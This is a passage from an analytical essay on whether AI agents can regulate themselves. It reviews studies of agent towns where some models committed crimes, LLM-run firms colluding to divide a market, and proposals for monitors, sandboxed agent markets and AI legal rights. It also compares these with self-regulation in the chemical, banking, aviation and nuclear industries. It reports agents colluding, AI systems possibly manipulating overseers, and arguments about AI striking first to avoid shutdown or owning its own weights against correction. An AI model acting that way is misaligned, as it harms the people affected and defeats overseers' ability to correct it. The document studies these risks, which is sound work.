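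The platform's operators had much more influence. Every agent regularly fetched instruction files from Moltbook and followed them, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after the operators changed these files. When the operators limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. When they banned cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community, such posts there fell by 83%. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect. Even after the operators made upvoting a step in the agents' routine, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

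Other things changed on Moltbook at the same time, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of each rule. After the operators loosened other rules, cryptocurrency's share of posts in the community covered by the ban rose to 53%, higher than before the ban. Across these findings, agents on Moltbook could observe and judge bad behaviour, recognising and criticising it, but they rarely did anything that would correct it. Sharp changes in behaviour usually came from decisions by the people who controlled the platform.

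### Ten agents in a town

Yetman's *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (2026), a news story from November, describes AI agents that turned to violence when nobody supervised them. It is based on *Emergence World* (2026), a study from the company Emergence AI in which Akkil, Kokku and colleagues put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had jobs, memories and more than 120 possible actions, and had to keep earning energy to stay alive. The town's constitution banned theft, violence, arson and deception, and the agents could add to it by a 70% vote at the town hall.

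The researchers created five such towns, which differed only in the models that ran the agents.

| Model | Crimes | Survivors | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in four days | 0 | A few proposals before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Proposals but no votes |
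| All four models | A quick rise, then a plateau | 3 | Many votes, close to deadlock |

Everyone in the first two towns survived, and both towns had working institutions, but crime was still rising in one of them at the end, according to Euronews (2026). Survival and voting are therefore poor signs of whether a society of agents keeps its own rules. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but its agents didn't look after themselves and all died within a week.

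Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs of the Grok town and concluded that its agents seem to have died from lack of energy, as the GPT-5-mini agents did, rather than from violence. They also point out that nothing enforced the town's rules. An agent could report a crime at the police station, but the report had no effect. By Ostrom's standards, the town had a constitution and collective choice but no working sanctions, so its crime is weak evidence of what a group with proper enforcement could achieve.

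Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version of the town to test enforcement, using a Grok model for every agent. Punishing an agent did not change how it behaved afterwards, but software that refused harmful actions in advance prevented them. The researchers had helped design that software. Most of the crime came from one agent whose profile included instructions to stir up conflict, so the result may not hold for other agents or punishments. Still, the result fits the pattern on Moltbook, where limits that agents could not ignore worked better than disapproval.

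The exact crime counts also deserve little weight. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but published figures from only one run of each. In the simplest version of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 across three runs with identical rules.

The Claude town is the best case for self-government in this study. But its assembly approved 98% of proposals, so it settled few conflicts, and its institutions never had to enforce anything because there were no crimes. The peace may have come from the way Anthropic trained the model. It also depended on which other agents were in the town, since Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town. A developer who tests a model only among its own copies could miss this.

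### Where the stakes come from

Fines worked in Törbel because the villagers cared about their money. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that a group can maintain a norm only if its members have a stake (something they act as if they care about) that others can affect. In most experiments with language models, the researchers supply that stake by telling the agents to maximise their points or by describing a game whose payoffs make the aim obvious. The agents' behaviour then follows largely from the payoffs, so it reveals little about which norms they would uphold without those payoffs.

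Anagnou and Salge apply this to *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which explained to its agents how the game calculated their payoffs but did not tell them to maximise anything. A model is likely to recognise a public goods game from its training data. By contrast, an agent that buys supplies for a company may be told to get a good deal and also tend to be helpful to the seller's agent, with no score for either. Its priorities depend on its training and on how it interprets its instructions, so a game with explicit payoffs is a poor guide to the norms that thousands of such agents would form.

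*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) removes part of the problem by giving agents no table of payoffs, so they have to learn from experience what fishing and punishing lead to. But the researchers still decide the stakes, because an agent whose wealth falls below zero starves and leaves the game. In a version with simple programmed agents instead of language models, cooperation faded once the researchers switched off punishment, as Ostrom's account would predict.

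The objection is strong against the claim that agents will develop and enforce good norms by themselves, but weaker against using these experiments to study risks. Companies will also give agents stakes when they tell them to maximise profit, so it is useful to know how agents then behave. The objection also suggests why punishment might fail. A fine deters an agent only if losing the money changes what it does. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to improve, then carry on as before, so researchers have to measure its actions.

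They also propose a test that would settle the doubt about the Claude town. Researchers would rerun the town with no way for the agents to reward or punish each other. If crime appeared, the agents had been enforcing order among themselves; if not, the order came from something else, most likely the developer's training.

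## Designed institutions and the oversight they keep

People had designed most of the limits that changed agents' behaviour on Moltbook and in the simulated towns. Several alignment proposals start from that observation. They would have people design an institution for the agents and leave most of the daily work to it.

Chai follows the economist Douglass North in defining an institution as a constraint that people devise to structure their dealings with each other. The definition covers formal rules such as laws, informal ones such as customs, and the enforcement that makes both binding.

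As Harré (2025) explains in *From Firms to Computation*, the economist Masahiko Aoki noted that "institution" can mean either the rules of a game or a stable pattern that arises from playing it. Suppose refund agents everywhere come to approve any claim under £10 because shops that argue over small sums lose customers. This is spontaneous order, since nobody wrote the rule and each agent follows it to keep customers. If a trade association writes the same rule and suspends shops that break it, the rule is a designed institution. Someone has to write the rule, check whether shops follow it and suspend those that don't, so a designed institution keeps at least some of the four functions of oversight.

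### Costs inside one system

Chai would build the institution into a single AI system. Its five modules, called Exploration, Reasoning, Knowledge, Rules and Adaptation, compete for limited computing resources. A matrix records how strongly each module helps or restrains each of the others. A designer might, for instance, have Rules restrain Exploration with a strength of 0.3.

He gives the example of a question that the system could answer cheaply by making something up:

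1. Knowledge detects that the invented answer conflicts with its records and imposes a cost on Adaptation, which helped the system take the shortcut.
2. Rules detects the inconsistency too and imposes a cost on Exploration, which produced the invention.
3. Reasoning signals that it could have found a true answer with more resources.
4. The modules behind the invention get less in later rounds, so honest work becomes the cheaper strategy.

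This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it has a gap at the first step. If Knowledge has no records on the subject, an invented answer conflicts with nothing. The mechanism also detects inconsistency rather than harm. Accurate instructions for committing fraud would contradict none of the system's records, so Rules would have to stop them, which it could do only if someone had given it a suitable rule.

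Chai leaves people three jobs. They decide which modules exist, set the starting strengths in the matrix, and keep watching the system as a whole. They watch it through indicators instead of individual answers. Warning signs include Rules' share of the resources falling towards zero and a single module taking a growing share without producing better results.

He also concedes that competition can settle into a stable but useless state, where all the modules might give bland, noncommittal answers because that is easiest. He calls human oversight "a permanent structural requirement", so the system he argues for is less independent of overseers than his title suggests.

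### A fenced market for agents

Google DeepMind's proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety*, addresses groups of AI agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents. For example, agents that separately find a company's filings, extract the figures and analyse them might together produce a financial report that none could write alone. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do.

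They would have such agents trade with each other inside a sandbox, a computing environment with controlled connections to the outside world. It would have four layers of protection:

1. **Market design.** Gates control what enters and leaves. Every agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and agents doing high-stakes work put down a deposit that they lose if they act maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when risk indicators jump.
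2. **Baseline agent safety.** Agents must meet minimum standards before they can enter, including that authorised people can shut them down.
3. **Monitoring and oversight.** Software tracks risks in real time, and certified human overseers investigate and intervene.
4. **Regulation.** Governments and insurers assign liability, set standards and prevent any group of agents from gaining too much power.

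The permanent identities are meant to stop an excluded agent from returning under another name. The charges for harm to others address externalities, which ordinary competition does not correct. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee because it makes the database worse for everyone else.

Tomašev and colleagues think that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because regulators can see transactions between agents but cannot easily see what happens inside a single system. That is a good reason to prefer a group, though visible transactions can still be hard to interpret. Agents can collude through public prices without sending any messages for a regulator to find, so the proposal includes a search for suspicious correlations in outcomes.

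Human oversight is harder to scale because people are supposed to verify agents' outputs before they affect the outside world, so their workload grows with how much useful work the agents do. Tomašev and colleagues admit that these checks may be too slow for the market to stay competitive, and that a capable system might manipulate the people doing the checks. They also warn that someone could capture the central bodies and use the safeguards as weapons.

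### Contracts need courts

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They worry that without these rights, a capable system whose goals differ from those of the company running it has a reason to strike first, because the company can shut it down or reprogram it. People who expect this have a reason to strike even earlier.

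In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

Courts can enforce smaller deals, such as trading computing power for a new vaccine. If both parties keep the deal, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. Without a court, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing, so both have a reason to cheat. If a court makes the cheater pay damages that leave each party with 2, keeping the deal is better whether the other side keeps it (3 instead of 2) or not (2 instead of 1).

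Each trade is worth little, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

This calculation gives future gains the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more trades, but this holds only for very patient parties. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a 0.1% chance in each round that trade will end for some other reason, δ is 0.999 and the series is worth 3,000, so attacking is the better choice. The payoffs are only illustrative, but peace in this model depends on both sides expecting to trade for a very long time.

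Trust matters even when future payoffs count as much as present ones, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, getting 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help here too, by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein argue that an economy full of AI agents would need courts and formal law because it would be vast and impersonal. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued in *Order Without Law* (1991) that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes mostly through informal norms and reputation, but Salib and Goldstein reply that this works when the same few people keep dealing with each other. They would also attach duties to the rights they propose for AI systems. For example, AI systems might have to log how they use computing power, give regulators copies of their weights (the numbers that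 make up a model) and get human oversight before improving their own abilities. AI systems would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy.

This arrangement would not restrain a system that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and they argue for giving rights mainly to systems that are strong enough to be dangerous but weak enough to have something to lose.

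Some proposals would do without the court. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) suggests self-enforcing contracts, which both sides keep because doing so benefits them, on the grounds that monitoring AI systems is too hard. But the same difficulty affects these contracts, because a party that cannot tell whether the other has cheated does not know when to stop cooperating. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI system inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and relies on incentives to maintain peace even if the system only pretends to accept the arrangement. If those incentives failed, the ownership right would obstruct anyone who tried to correct the system.

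Giving an AI system rights need not take away people's power to stop it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law balances rights against each other and would allow people to switch off such a system after due process. The legal procedure would take extra work.

### A regulator for two firms

Only one of these designs comes with a direct experimental test. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that agents can each seem aligned in isolation and still drift into collusion when they interact. They therefore propose moving the safety guarantee from training to rules that software enforces while the agents run. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) explains that nobody can assume artificial agents have internalized values, so their rules must always include a penalty for breaking them.

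In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, made two products. They could not communicate, but each saw the history of outputs, prices and profits.

The firms can collude by dividing the market. The experiment replicates one by Lin and colleagues. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and another for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed. The price of each product is 100 minus half of the two firms' combined output of it. If both firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, prices are about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can produce 60 units, charge 70 and earn 1,800.

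Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned.** The prompt told each firm to maximise its long-run profit.
- **Written ban.** The prompt also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions, but nothing happened to a firm that disobeyed.
- **Enforced rules.** Two programs, the Oracle and the Controller, watched the market and imposed penalties.

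The Oracle is ordinary code with fixed thresholds and uses no language model. It opens a case if the firms make large changes in the same direction at once, if their outputs stay suspiciously similar, or if one firm dominates a product or specialises too much. The Controller then applies the penalties, starting with a warning and moving on to fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It can also suspend a firm for several rounds. A firm can regain good standing by behaving well, and both firms receive a notice of their status each round.

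The fines are meant to make collusion unprofitable. If p is the probability of a penalty, S its size and Δπ the extra profit from collusion, the penalty deters a firm that cares only about profit when

pS ≥ Δπ.

In the example above, Δπ is about 356 per round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it deters collusion if the chance of a fine is at least 56% in each round. With a 100% fine, a chance of about 20% is enough.

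The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their competitive levels. They ran each of six model combinations 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. The table shows the average scores.

| Models running the two firms | Ungoverned | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
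| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All 90 runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect. The Grok-4 Fast firms colluded less under it, but the GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more. Enforcement reduced the score for all six combinations. If enforcement had made no difference, all six scores would have moved in the same direction only 3.1% of the time (p = .031).

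The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the score uses two of the measures that the Oracle watches. Firms that each made a balanced mix of products but held back total output could score well while customers still paid high prices. Total profits fell by 16%, as they would with more competition, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms under investigation repeatedly received notices to diversify and avoid dividing the market, and this advice was more specific and frequent than the written ban's. A fourth regime, with the notices but no penalties, would have separated the two effects.

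The regulator took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the firms did not simply learn to comply and leave it idle. The experiment shows that automatic enforcement can reduce market division while it is running. A longer run could show whether the firms would keep competing after someone switched it off.

### What moving oversight saves

The table shows who performs each function of oversight in the four designs.

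| Function | Competing modules | Fenced agent market | Contract rights | Regulated two-firm market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Designers | Market designers and regulators | Lawmakers and the parties to each contract | Researchers |
| Observing | Modules, with people watching indicators | Software and certified overseers | The other party and regulators | Oracle |
| Judging | Competition between modules, with people judging drift | AI judges and human investigators | Courts | Oracle's fixed thresholds |
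| Correcting | Loss of resources, or a redesign by people | Lost deposits, circuit breakers, shutdown | Damages and other penalties | Controller |

A critic who says that oversight has only moved would be right under the definition of explicit oversight. Even in the last column, where no person does anything during a run, the Oracle and the Controller act on the researchers' behalf.

A defender can reply that the aim is to move oversight. No one had to read the firms' plans or approve their output, and the same code could monitor a thousand similar markets with very little extra human work. Judging every action takes more people as the number of actions grows, while tracking a few system-wide indicators may not. This seems to me the stronger argument for an institution whose rules cover the important harms. If the claim is only that oversight moves, the need for people to set the standards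 is no objection to it.

The savings are smaller than they look if the institution needs constant repair. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several sets of penalties before their main experiment, even though the market had only two firms and two products. They expect that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers secret for this reason, but agents need to know enough about a rule to follow it. As a compromise, the notices in the two-firm experiment listed the kinds of behaviour being monitored but not the exact thresholds.

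To show a real saving, someone would have to run both kinds of oversight on the same work and compare the human hours each needs to keep harm equally low. Suppose a chain of shops handles 10,000 refunds a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds takes about 83 hours of staff time. If indicators flag 1% of them and staff spend ten minutes on each flagged refund, the work takes about 17 hours.

The comparison would have to include planted frauds of kinds the designers had not foreseen, since an indicator that misses such frauds saves time only by letting them through. It would also have to count the hours people spend designing the rules, hearing appeals and adjusting the thresholds, and run long enough for the agents to adapt. If the rules took 1,000 hours to design, the chain would recover that time in about 15 days. But if the agents found a way around the rules every week and each repair took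 500 hours, checking every refund would take less time.

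## Self-regulation in human industries

Companies have tried to regulate themselves for decades, and some industries have enough data for researchers to determine whether it helped. Industry self-regulation is still explicit oversight, but it is privately run and weakens or removes the outside overseer. Proposals for AI systems that regulate each other would also do this.

### A code without penalties

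In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt.

The programme relied on reputation. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that most people could not tell one chemical company from another, so a careless company hurt all the others. This gave careful companies a reason to embarrass it in front of its peers and to teach it better methods.

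The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. Members had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of their waste, but the code set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

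Toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. To test whether the programme caused the decline, King and Lenox compared members with non-members across 3,606 plants. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. The companies that joined polluted more than similar companies to begin with, and afterwards improved more slowly than the rest of the industry.

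The finding that members improved more slowly is tentative. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. They could say with more confidence that membership had not sped up improvement.

Self-selection is also a problem. If companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution, they will look bad even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might lead the company to join, which would also enrol its Louisiana plant. The Louisiana plant's later emissions are then a fairer test of the programme.

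A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in an industry self-regulation programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of progress.

The exact figure depends on the method. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of its analyses, and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in a few. But neither version found that the programme made the average member's plants cleaner.

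The same programme does, however, appear to have reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

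A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Companies had a reason to use what they learned from each other when safety also benefited them, but nobody in the programme could make them act when it mainly benefited outsiders.

King and Lenox add that the companies had set out to protect their reputation, which they could also do by influencing public opinion. In control theory terms, the regulated variable was public opinion rather than pollution. Membership may even have made public opinion a worse guide to pollution, because it made clean and dirty companies look alike. The programme did not require independent certification until 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

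### Banks that could leave

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered large investment banks a voluntary arrangement. A bank that let the SEC supervise its whole group could use a more favourable method, based on mathematical models, to calculate how much capital it needed to absorb losses. The banks also needed group-wide supervision to avoid restrictions in Europe. Five of them, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, came under the SEC's direct supervision.

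Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 even though it had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that the agency's staff had seen many of the warning signs. They knew that the bank's mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers were short of staff and sometimes lacked expertise, but they did not make it reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The agency had also admitted four of the five banks to the programme before finishing its inspections, and it let the banks' internal auditors do work that the rules required external auditors to do.

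Of the four functions of oversight, observing worked reasonably well, but correcting did not. In the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), SEC chairman Christopher Cox blamed the programme's design, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" because banks could opt out of supervision whenever they liked.

This conclusion suited the head of the agency because it blamed the law rather than his staff. It may still be right, since a supervisor whom the banks can dismiss has a reason to be lenient with them. But the audit did not establish that the staff held back for this reason, nor did it try to determine why Bear Stearns collapsed.

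Many regulators at the time also trusted market discipline. They expected banks to lend carefully to protect their shareholders, and to check the soundness of anyone they did business with. The best-known believer in market discipline was Alan Greenspan, who had led the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, for 18 years. In *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (2008), he told Congress that he was in "a state of shocked disbelief" that market discipline had failed.

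He traced the failure to the way banks turned home loans into securities. Lenders sold risky mortgages to firms that bundled them and sold the bundles to investors. Many of these firms believed they could sell so quickly that their own money was never at risk, so they had no reason to check whether the borrowers could pay. The investors relied on credit ratings that were too favourable. Market discipline failed at the observing step because everyone left the checking to somebody else.

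Greenspan's remedy was to make the firms keep part of what they sold. A firm that sells all of a $100 million bundle of loans loses nothing if the loans turn out to be worthless, but a firm that keeps 5% loses $5 million, so it has a good reason to pay for some checks.

In the hearing's official record, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010), Greenspan admitted that he had "found a flaw" in his model of how the world works. He said he was shocked because he had seen 40 years of evidence that it worked very well. He also noted that the banks' risk models generally used data from only the previous two decades, which had been good years. A mechanism can have a long clean record simply because it has never faced much strain.

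Tom Davis, the committee's senior Republican, however, used the hearing to blame a "mishmash of regulations and regulators", each with too narrow a view. John Snow, a former Treasury secretary, pointed to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which could borrow cheaply because they appeared to have the government's backing. If lenders expected a rescue, they had less reason to be careful, so the crisis doesn't clearly show how markets behave without government.

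### Inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that American aircraft are safe, but it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays its authorised employees, but in this role they have to put the FAA's requirements first. The arrangement therefore depends on their professional integrity.

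Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the crashes in September 2020. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's authorised employees knew about this but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

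Here the process broke down between observing and judging. People with the right expertise saw the problem, but the authority that could have required a change did not learn what they knew. Bear Stearns's supervisors, by contrast, had the information but did not use it.

### Hostages of each other

The best-known success began with the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that obeying federal rules was not enough, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Nuclear plant operators then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

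The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at any nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) likewise attributes the companies' support for INPO to their recognition that each company's actions affect all the others.

INPO inspects each nuclear plant regularly. In 1991 the interval was about 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. INPO holds plants to a higher standard than the law does, but it has no legal power over them and relies on peer pressure. In a presentation on why this works, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed numerical grades, tough language, inspectors on loan from other companies and the personal involvement of chief executives. Inspection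 results also affect what a company pays for insurance.

If peer pressure failed, the regulator could still step in. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees described the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors stationed at each plant also had to read INPO's reports and make sure the company had told the NRC about any significant safety problem in them.

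*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that no American nuclear plant has had a comparable accident since Three Mile Island. It quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling the process used by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". It also cites 1998 research that found INPO's work had reduced unexpected shutdowns. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so operating safely is often also more profitable.

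It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this record. Every company with a plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC and the companies also had decades to learn from the accident. INPO had easier conditions than most industry bodies. King and Lenox note that it dealt with few companies and that government regulation limited the competition between them.

INPO does not publish its reports, which makes it easier for companies to be frank but leaves the public relying on the NRC for safety information. The GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

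The conditions that helped INPO are now weakening. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, many of them start-ups, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, which Nieh justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That seems risky to me, because the threat of NRC action helps support that culture.

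After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

### Conditions for success

The nuclear case suggests four conditions for self-regulation to work: one company's failure hurts them all, others can see violations, sanctions are credible, and a regulator can step in if needed. The table compares the four arrangements.

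| Arrangement | Shared fate | Visible violations | Credible sanctions | Regulator in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before outside certification | Strong for reputation | Accidents more than pollution | No | Existed, but did not enforce the codes |
| Voluntary supervision of banks | Strong in a crisis, but banks ignored it | To supervisors, but not to most lenders | Weak, because banks could leave | Lacked firm legal authority |
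| Certification by Boeing's employees | Weak, since a rival can gain from Boeing's troubles | To Boeing, but often not to the FAA | Yes, if the FAA knew | Depended on Boeing for information |
| INPO | Strong | To expert inspectors and peers | Grades, insurance costs and referral to the NRC | Inspected independently |

Shared fate does not by itself give each company enough reason to operate safely. Suppose 50 companies run reactors, and a serious accident at any of them would cost each company $2 billion. One company can save $5 million a year on maintenance by accepting an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year. This adds only $2 million a year to its own expected losses, so neglecting maintenance is profitable, but it adds $98 million a year to the combined expected losses of the other 49.

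Companies that share a fate have a strong reason to police a careless member, but they must also be able to find out what it is doing and stop it. Törbel's villagers could do both because they counted the cows and fined offenders. Chemical companies had much the same reason to police each other but little power to do it.

Four cases cannot show which conditions are essential, especially as INPO had all of them at once. Short and Toffel (2010) provide better evidence on regulators in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and examined which of those that promised to regulate themselves actually improved. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Facilities with a poor compliance record, which had the most to fix, were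 less likely to keep it.

Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on a promise to regulate themselves if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. Regulators therefore seem to do better by inspecting everyone closely than by threatening individual companies until they promise to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

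### Promises by AI companies

AI companies' safety promises started out much like Responsible Care. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, each company agreed to define the levels of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those levels, it would not develop or release the model. But each company set its own levels, the document contained no penalties, and a company could back out, as the investment banks could.

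State laws have since made some of these promises enforceable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

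This is a clear improvement on the earlier cases. Employee protection addresses the fear that Boeing's staff described, and mandatory reporting makes some violations visible. There is now also a regulator with legal powers.

The California law also has familiar weak points. A company still writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be covered by these rules. For comparison, neglecting maintenance would have saved the imaginary reactor company $5 million a year.

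The fates of AI companies are also less closely tied than those of nuclear operators were. A disaster at one AI company could bring strict regulation for all of them, but they compete hard for customers in the meantime.

### Two objections

The evidence on Boeing and the banks can fairly be called biased, because investigators study disasters rather than quiet successes. Nobody would have examined Boeing's authorised employees so closely if the planes had not crashed. The FAA had been delegating such work for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes show how delegation can fail but not how often it does.

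The objection is weaker against the studies of Responsible Care and the Clean Air Act. Researchers chose those programmes because data existed on thousands of plants, including many where nothing dramatic happened. These studies also show that failure can go unnoticed. Emissions fell by half across the industry, so Responsible Care could easily have passed for a success if nobody had compared its members with other companies.

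A stronger objection is that state regulators fail too. The SEC's staff saw the warning signs at Bear Stearns and did not act on them. The Federal Reserve had the authority to stop much of the irresponsible mortgage lending but did not. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying. The Three Mile Island accident happened at a plant that the NRC regulated.

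It would be unfair to compare real self-regulation with an ideal regulator, but that does not mean an industry does better alone. INPO and the NRC worked well partly because they were separate. INPO knew more about how plants ran, and the NRC could shut one down. Separation helps less when one party relies on the other's judgment, as the FAA did with Boeing, because it can then repeat the other's mistakes.

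### How far the comparison carries over

These cases are fairly direct evidence about the companies that develop AI, which have shareholders, reputations and competitors like other companies. They are much weaker evidence about populations of AI systems, which differ from companies in some ways that make self-regulation more likely to work and in others that make it less likely.

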